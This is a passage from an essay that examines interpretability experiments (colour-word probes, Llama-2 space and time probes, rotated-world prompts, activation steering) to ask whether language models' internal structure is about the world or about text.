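The farmers and the sailors are imaginary, and their two subjects match perfectly. Real text matches the world less well. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, for example, although Canberra is the capital. In such cases researchers can check whether a model's internal structure fits the facts or the text better, and which fit affects what the model writes. The best-known experiments mostly measured the fit to the world, so they answer only part of the question.

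### Colour words

Colour was an early test case because a text-only model has never received a colour as input. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) examined the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used a lexicon in which 51 speakers of American English had named each of 330 colour samples. They gave each sample a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

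For each pair of the 18 most common colour words, the researchers measured how similar a model's internal states were and how similar the two colours look. They then compared the two sets of similarities using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For sentences such as "the skirt is blue", the correlation was 0.24 in BERT's best layer. Given two random pairs of colours, the pair with more similar states in BERT is also the pair that looks more alike to people roughly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant.

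Abdou and colleagues also tested simpler methods on text. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and a table of how often words occur within three places of each other scored 0.17. BERT hardly improves on fastText on this measure, although they describe large language models as markedly better than these simpler methods. So most of the match with colour vision can be obtained from simple patterns of word use.

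In their second method, they trained a linear map to predict a sample's position in CIELAB from the model's vectors. After subtracting the score for shuffled positions, the models reached 0.74 to 0.78 at their best layers. But each sample's input was the average of the vectors for the names people had given it, weighted by how many people had used each name. Those people could see the samples, so the names they chose already carried much of the information needed to predict the positions. Averaging even 18 arbitrary vectors this way would preserve the proportions of the names, and samples that look alike get similar proportions. This may be why the tables of word counts also scored 0.70 to 0.72.

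The mismatches are more informative. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", match human vision less well, and words that often modify nouns match it better. Warm colours match better than cool ones, and the researchers suggest this is because people talk about warm-coloured objects more efficiently. So the models' colour space departs from human vision partly in ways that follow word use. This favours the view that the structure is about patterns of text, though a person's beliefs about colours could also be distorted by how others talk about them. Preliminary tests of two models trained on images as well as text found no major differences.

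### Why a probe can't choose the target

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of text-only models. They trained only *probes*, which are simple models that predict some property from a network's internal states, and left the language models unchanged. Williams is wrong to say that they trained the language models on a special dataset of dates and locations.

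They gave Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places around the world, recorded its internal state at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from that state. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of dates: when historical figures died, when works of art and entertainment came out, and when the *New York Times* published its headlines. They then tested each probe on examples it had not been trained on. The scores below are *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe predicts.

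| What the probe predicts | Llama-2, 7 billion connections | Llama-2, 70 billion connections |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of works | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

A probe with an extra non-linear layer did little better than a linear one, which suggests that the network's activity varies roughly linearly with place and date.

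These scores show that the internal states contain a good deal of information about geography. They can't show that geography is the target, because the researchers chose it when they chose the labels. The formula for the probe makes this clear:

*Ŵ* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + *λI*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*.

Here each row of *A* contains the network's internal state for one place, and *Y* contains the true coordinates. *λ* limits the size of the probe's weights, and *Ŵ* contains the weights that turn a state into a predicted position.

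Suppose we change the sign of every longitude in *Y*, so that the probe is fitted to a mirror image of the Earth with Tokyo in the west and New York in the east. The formula then gives longitude weights with the opposite sign, so every predicted longitude changes sign too. The errors stay the same size, and *R*² is still 0.91. The probe would do equally well at predicting positions on a globe in a museum. A high score rules out domains with a different layout, since a probe for randomly assigned coordinates would fail, but it doesn't rule out an isomorphic domain.

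The probe may even have created some of the map's geometry. Gurnee and Tegmark explain that a network might record only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the labels and put each place near the middle of its country. The result would look like a map even if the network did not represent where the countries are.

To check this, they trained probes without any places from a given country and then tested them on that country's places. The error for each place was the proportion of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probes usually put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right position. The researchers take this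 as weak evidence that the network has learned spatial features, while the probe memorises how to convert "model coordinates to human coordinates".

The places with known coordinates are anchors, as on a map, and the researchers supplied them. The arrangement came from the network, and the labels determined which arrangement on the Earth it matched. This doesn't show that the network's states have no anchors of their own, because a probe would have to convert those states into coordinates either way.

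A more recent method has the same limitation. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits flexible curves and surfaces, rather than a straight line through time or a flat map, to the internal states of the smallest Llama-2 model. It uses 29,503 works and 17,381 places in the United States from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. The labels are still release dates and coordinates, so the method may describe the internal structure better without giving any further reason to decide what that structure is about.

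### Maps in the word counts

Simple patterns in text already fit the world quite well. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) reports that some properties of geographical maps can be recovered from how often words occur together. A network whose internal structure fits the world therefore may not have gone beyond the text.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compared language models with Word2Vec, an older method that learns one vector for each word from its neighbours in text. With a non-linear probe, the average error in locating a city was 2,612 kilometres for Word2Vec, 3,315 for the large version of BERT and 4,613 for GPT-2. With a linear probe, large BERT did better than Word2Vec, but the other language models did not. All these maps are poor, since even the smallest average error is longer than the distance from Oslo to Rome. Llama-2's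 map is much better, but these studies don't show how much of the improvement comes from tracking places and how much from tracking text in more detail.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a test that counts a model of the world inside a network as *learned* only if no equally simple function can read the same model directly from the network's input data. They point out that tables of word co-occurrence already contain a rough linear model of geography and other domains, and conclude that more work is needed to show that Llama-2's map is learned in this sense. For colours, their test would compare BERT with fastText, and the small difference between those two suggests why the test matters.

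If a network failed the test, that wouldn't show that its states are about text. The word counts resemble a map because people live in places and write about them, so a network that copied the counts exactly would still have a causal history that leads back to those places. The test measures how much a network added to its input, and borrowing reference doesn't require adding anything.

An experiment can easily fail to rule out that a network's internal structure is about the text rather than the world, as in one example that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss. In 2017 researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the unit at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the unit as modelling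 the writer's feelings. But if people judge those feelings by reading the review, their judgements fit the tone of the text equally well. Sarcastic reviews, or cheerful reviews by people paid to write them, might separate feelings from tone.

### Compass points in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested language models with prompts rather than a probe. They gave the models a few examples and checked whether the models could extend them. For directions, each example was a small grid of zeros with a single 1, followed by a word for the 1's position, such as "northeast". For colours, each example paired the three numbers that computers use for a colour with its name. They tested four versions of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion connections, and GPT-3, with 175 billion.

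In one test, the prompt showed only some of the words in a domain, such as "north" and "east", and the model had to apply others, such as "south" and "west". Because tables of colours and their codes are common on the web, a model might succeed by remembering them. Patel and Pavlick therefore created *rotated worlds*, in which every word moved to a new position but kept its relations to the others. In one, "north" goes with the usual position of "east", and "south" with that of "west". They also created *random worlds*, in which they assigned words to positions without preserving any relations.

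The results for GPT-3's first answers on words missing from the prompt were as follows:

| Domain | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "left" and "top" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | below 1% |

The smaller models did little better than guessing on the first two domains. GPT-3's scores were low even with generous scoring, which counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a model relying on a look-up table could hardly have done this, so the natural explanation is that GPT-3 had learned the structure of the colour space.

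This seems right, but the structure alone didn't determine which word went with which direction. The compass directions form a ring, so an internal structure that fits the true directions fits the rotated ones equally well. The examples in the prompt acted as anchors, tying the words to positions on the ring. As with the seasons, two neighbouring anchors such as "north" and "east" are enough to settle the whole ring. Anchors alone weren't enough either, because in the random worlds, where relations between the words no longer helped, GPT-3 scored about as badly as guessing, or worse, on directions it had not been shown.

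A supporter of structural theories might reply that the prompt only overrode anchors that training had already supplied. Some evidence supports this. In a separate test, GPT-3 was given examples of all the directions and had to recognise them in a new grid. Its top three answers included the right one 88 per cent of the time in the true world and 76 per cent in the rotated ones. But for spatial words the difference was only one point, and Patel and Pavlick found that rotation did not consistently lower performance.

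The motivating example for the experiment is someone lost in the woods. If another person points east and tells her it is north, she will infer that south is to the west. Her word "north" still refers to north, but she has a false belief about where north is. Likewise, the fact that a model follows misleading examples doesn't show that its words referred to nothing beforehand. The experiment measures inference, which depends on the structure and the examples, whereas a causal theorist would say that a word's history determines its reference. According to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), a robust representation of directions should not be sensitive to changes such as swapped or rotated axes. If that is a good standard for reasoning about directions, then the structure of a representation that meets it can't by itself determine which actual directions it is about.

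The grids also limit what the experiment can show about the world outside text. A 1 in the top row is north only by the convention that puts north at the top of a map, so the prompt connects the word "north" to a pattern of characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish linking a word to something else inside a system from fixing what the word refers to, and that distinction applies here too.

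Results from recent models are mixed. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning in eight languages. On a sub-task involving rotation, GPT-4o passed 27 per cent of the time in Korean, 2 per cent in English and never in Spanish. The layout of a space doesn't depend on the language used to describe it, so these differences suggest that the models' performance depends heavily on wording. But the models could also fail because they put answers in the wrong format, and a wrong answer doesn't show what an internal state is about.

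### Matching words to pictures

*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) is the comparison of text-only models with image networks that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite. The fullest version of the comparison covers fourteen networks of each kind. For each concept, the researchers averaged an image network's states over many pictures, and averaged a language model's states for the word over sentences from Wikipedia.

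They then looked for a rotation that would turn one space into the other. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, so it can succeed only if distances between concepts are similar on both sides. They fitted it on 70 per cent of the concepts, for which they supplied the correct pairs of words and pictures, and tested it on the rest. For each picture, the task was to find the right word among 79,059. With the best combinations, the right word was among the 100 nearest about 64 per cent of the time. Random choice would achieve 0.15 per cent, and matching by word length and frequency achieved 0.6 per cent.

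The researchers argue that language models and image networks learn from independent data whose only common source is the world, so any similarity between them must arise because both model the world. They limit this claim to image networks trained without supervision, but two of their three kinds had learned to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen and named. The third, MAE, had learned only to fill in missing parts of pictures, and it matched the language models least well. The networks differ in other ways too, so we can't tell how much the human categories contributed to the match.

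Even the correct matches contain traces of text. For a picture of a royal palm, the nearest 100 words included "royal palm", "oil palm" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo", "paladins" and "palmtop". The last three are connected with the tree only by their first letters. The language model's space therefore seems partly organised by spelling, which the image networks have no information about.

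As with the rotated worlds, the researchers supplied anchors, here the known pairs of words and pictures. In a separate check, they scrambled the connection between words and vectors, and the score fell to 0.11 per cent. The experiment therefore supports Ramidi and Scharp's proposal that the two structures have a shared cause, but it doesn't show that the text-only model could pick out the picture's subject before the researchers connected the structures.

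### Changing the internal states

Probes and comparisons do not show whether a model uses the structure they find. To check this, researchers change an internal state and observe what happens to the output.

In the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark tested a single unit whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model the name of a song, film or book followed by "was written in 19" and held the unit at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted. So the unit affects answers about dates. But because the output is a digit, the unit could represent either "later in time" or "a higher digit in sentences about dates".

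Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion connections. They identified the vector that changes "Poland" to "Warsaw", discussed earlier as evidence that models use relations between their states. They found that the parts of a transformer called feedforward networks typically add such vectors. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) shows how a similar vector affects a model's ordinary writing. GPT-J normally continued a sentence about travelling to Italy by recommending Florence, but with the vector added it recommended Rome and called it "the largest city in the world".

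The intervention changed which city the model named, but it didn't make the rest of the sentence true. It shows that the step from country to capital has an effect, but it doesn't show which target's match explains the model's success, which Williams requires. The target could be the relation between a country and its capital, or the relation between two names that people write in sentences about capitals.

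Merullo and colleagues found the same mechanism when a model capitalizes a word or puts a verb in the past tense. Those tasks relate words to words, so finding a vector that performs a step doesn't show that the step concerns anything outside language. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) also tests both relations between things in the world, such as Indonesia and Jakarta, and relations based on spelling, such as "ostrich" and P, the letter after its initial.

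A 2023 experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues, which Williams describes, comes closest to testing whether the target of a model's internal structure is the world. They trained probes to find latitude and longitude in two text-only models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. For prompts such as "Tokyo is located in the country of", they then changed the models' internal states so that the probes' readings moved towards or away from the city's true coordinates. Moving the readings away made the models much worse at naming the right country. Moving them closer helped only a little, which the researchers attribute to the models already performing near their best.

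This is better evidence than a probe's score because moving the internal state along the probe's direction changed the model's answers. However, the country labels are still a problem. If the probe had built its map from separate features for each country, moving the internal state away from Tokyo's coordinates would weaken the feature for Japan, and the model would do worse at naming the country even if it represented no distances. Asking which of two cities is farther north would be a better test, although text can also contain that answer.

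Williams has two further objections. First, these models were trained without human feedback, so on his account they succeed when they predict the text, but the researchers scored their answers by the facts. Second, the researchers moved the states only towards and away from the real coordinates, without comparing this with any pattern in the text.

### Williams's separating test

Williams proposes a comparison that would deal with both objections. Researchers would change the geometry of one layer of a network in two ways. One change would bring it closer to the facts, for example by moving the step from "Australia" so that it leads to Canberra. The other would bring it closer to the statistics of text, so that the step leads to Sydney. Nigeria is a similar case, since Abuja is the capital but Lagos is better known. If the model relies on a match with the facts, there should be a layer at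 which the first change improves performance more than the second, other things being equal. Weakening the match with the facts should also do more harm than weakening the match with the text. Performance again means predicting text for a model trained only on next tokens, and giving true answers for one trained with human feedback for truthfulness.

The test can work only if the two patterns differ, and there is more than one pattern in the text, as Australia and Williams's example of Poland's move to Kraków show:

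| Pattern | Australia | Poland just after the move |
|---|---|---|
| The capital in fact | Canberra | Kraków |
| The city most often mentioned with the country | Sydney | Warsaw |
| The city most people call the capital | Canberra | Warsaw |

Most people who complete "The capital of Australia is" write "Canberra", so a change towards Sydney would make the model worse on either measure. Success here would show that the model doesn't simply name the city that occurs most often with the country, but not whether it matches the facts or what people say about capitals. Even older word vectors could do something similar. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that the step from France to Paris, applied to Florida, led to Tallahassee, not Miami.

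To separate the facts from what people say, the test needs questions that people often get wrong. A few writers must still get them right, so that the model has had some chance to learn the truth. Suppose that for some question 70 per cent of writers give the same wrong answer and 30 per cent give the right one. A model that predicts the text perfectly gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, and its average loss on that word is 0.88 bits. Changing that probability in either direction, towards the facts or towards the mistake, raises the loss. With a well-trained model, then, the researchers may have to compare how much each change raises it.

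The result of that comparison depends on what counts as a change of the same size. If we move the probability by 0.2 in each direction, the loss rises by 0.12 bits towards the truth and by 0.22 towards the mistake. But adding a vector to a network's last layer changes the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, by a fixed amount. If we move the log-odds by 1 in each direction, the loss rises by 0.17 bits towards the truth and by 0.13 towards the mistake. So equal changes in probability suggest that the match with the mistake matters less, while equal changes in log-odds suggest that it matters more. Researchers would have to settle this before the test could give a clear result, perhaps by comparing the two changes over a range of sizes.

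### What the results could show about causal history

If the change towards the facts matters more, even where most writers are mistaken, that would be good evidence that the model relies on a structure that fits the world better than it fits what people most often write. It would also count against the view that the step from country to capital is only about words. But the model learned that structure from text, presumably from writers who got the facts right, so the result wouldn't by itself rule out that the structure follows a more complicated pattern in the text, such as what careful writers say.

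The test also wouldn't show that the model's history determines what its states are about. It examines only the finished network, so it can't distinguish the farmers' model from the sailors' model. The seasons and the compass directions are isomorphic, so any change that brought the internal geometry closer to one would also bring it closer to the other.

If the change towards the text mattered more, the result would support a proximal target for the relation that the researchers changed. It wouldn't show that the model's state for Sydney is about the word "Sydney". Luke still referred to Peano although his only belief about him was false, and someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a false belief about Sydney. On the causal theory of reference, a model could get the relation wrong, or use a relation between words, while its states for the two cities kept their borrowed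 targets.

If the two changes had about the same effect, that could be because the two patterns are too similar on the questions the researchers chose, because the model uses both, or because it stores capitals in a different layer. So a null result would be weak evidence for or against the claim that causal history fixes what the structure is about.

Causal history does affect the test in one respect: it determines what counts as success. Suppose developers make two copies of a model and train one of them with human feedback for truthfulness. The raters would mark down false answers but happen to see none, so the copies stay identical. On a topic where most writers are mistaken, the same change towards the facts could then improve the copy with feedback, which we score by truth, and worsen the other, which we score by how well it predicts text.

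Researchers could also vary the history directly by training two models on the same text and then giving each model human feedback. The first model's raters would check the facts, while the second model's raters would share the common mistakes. If the internal step from country to capital became more accurate only in the first model, this would show that the raters' contact with the facts had changed the structure. The experiment would detect the difference in history through its effect on the structure.
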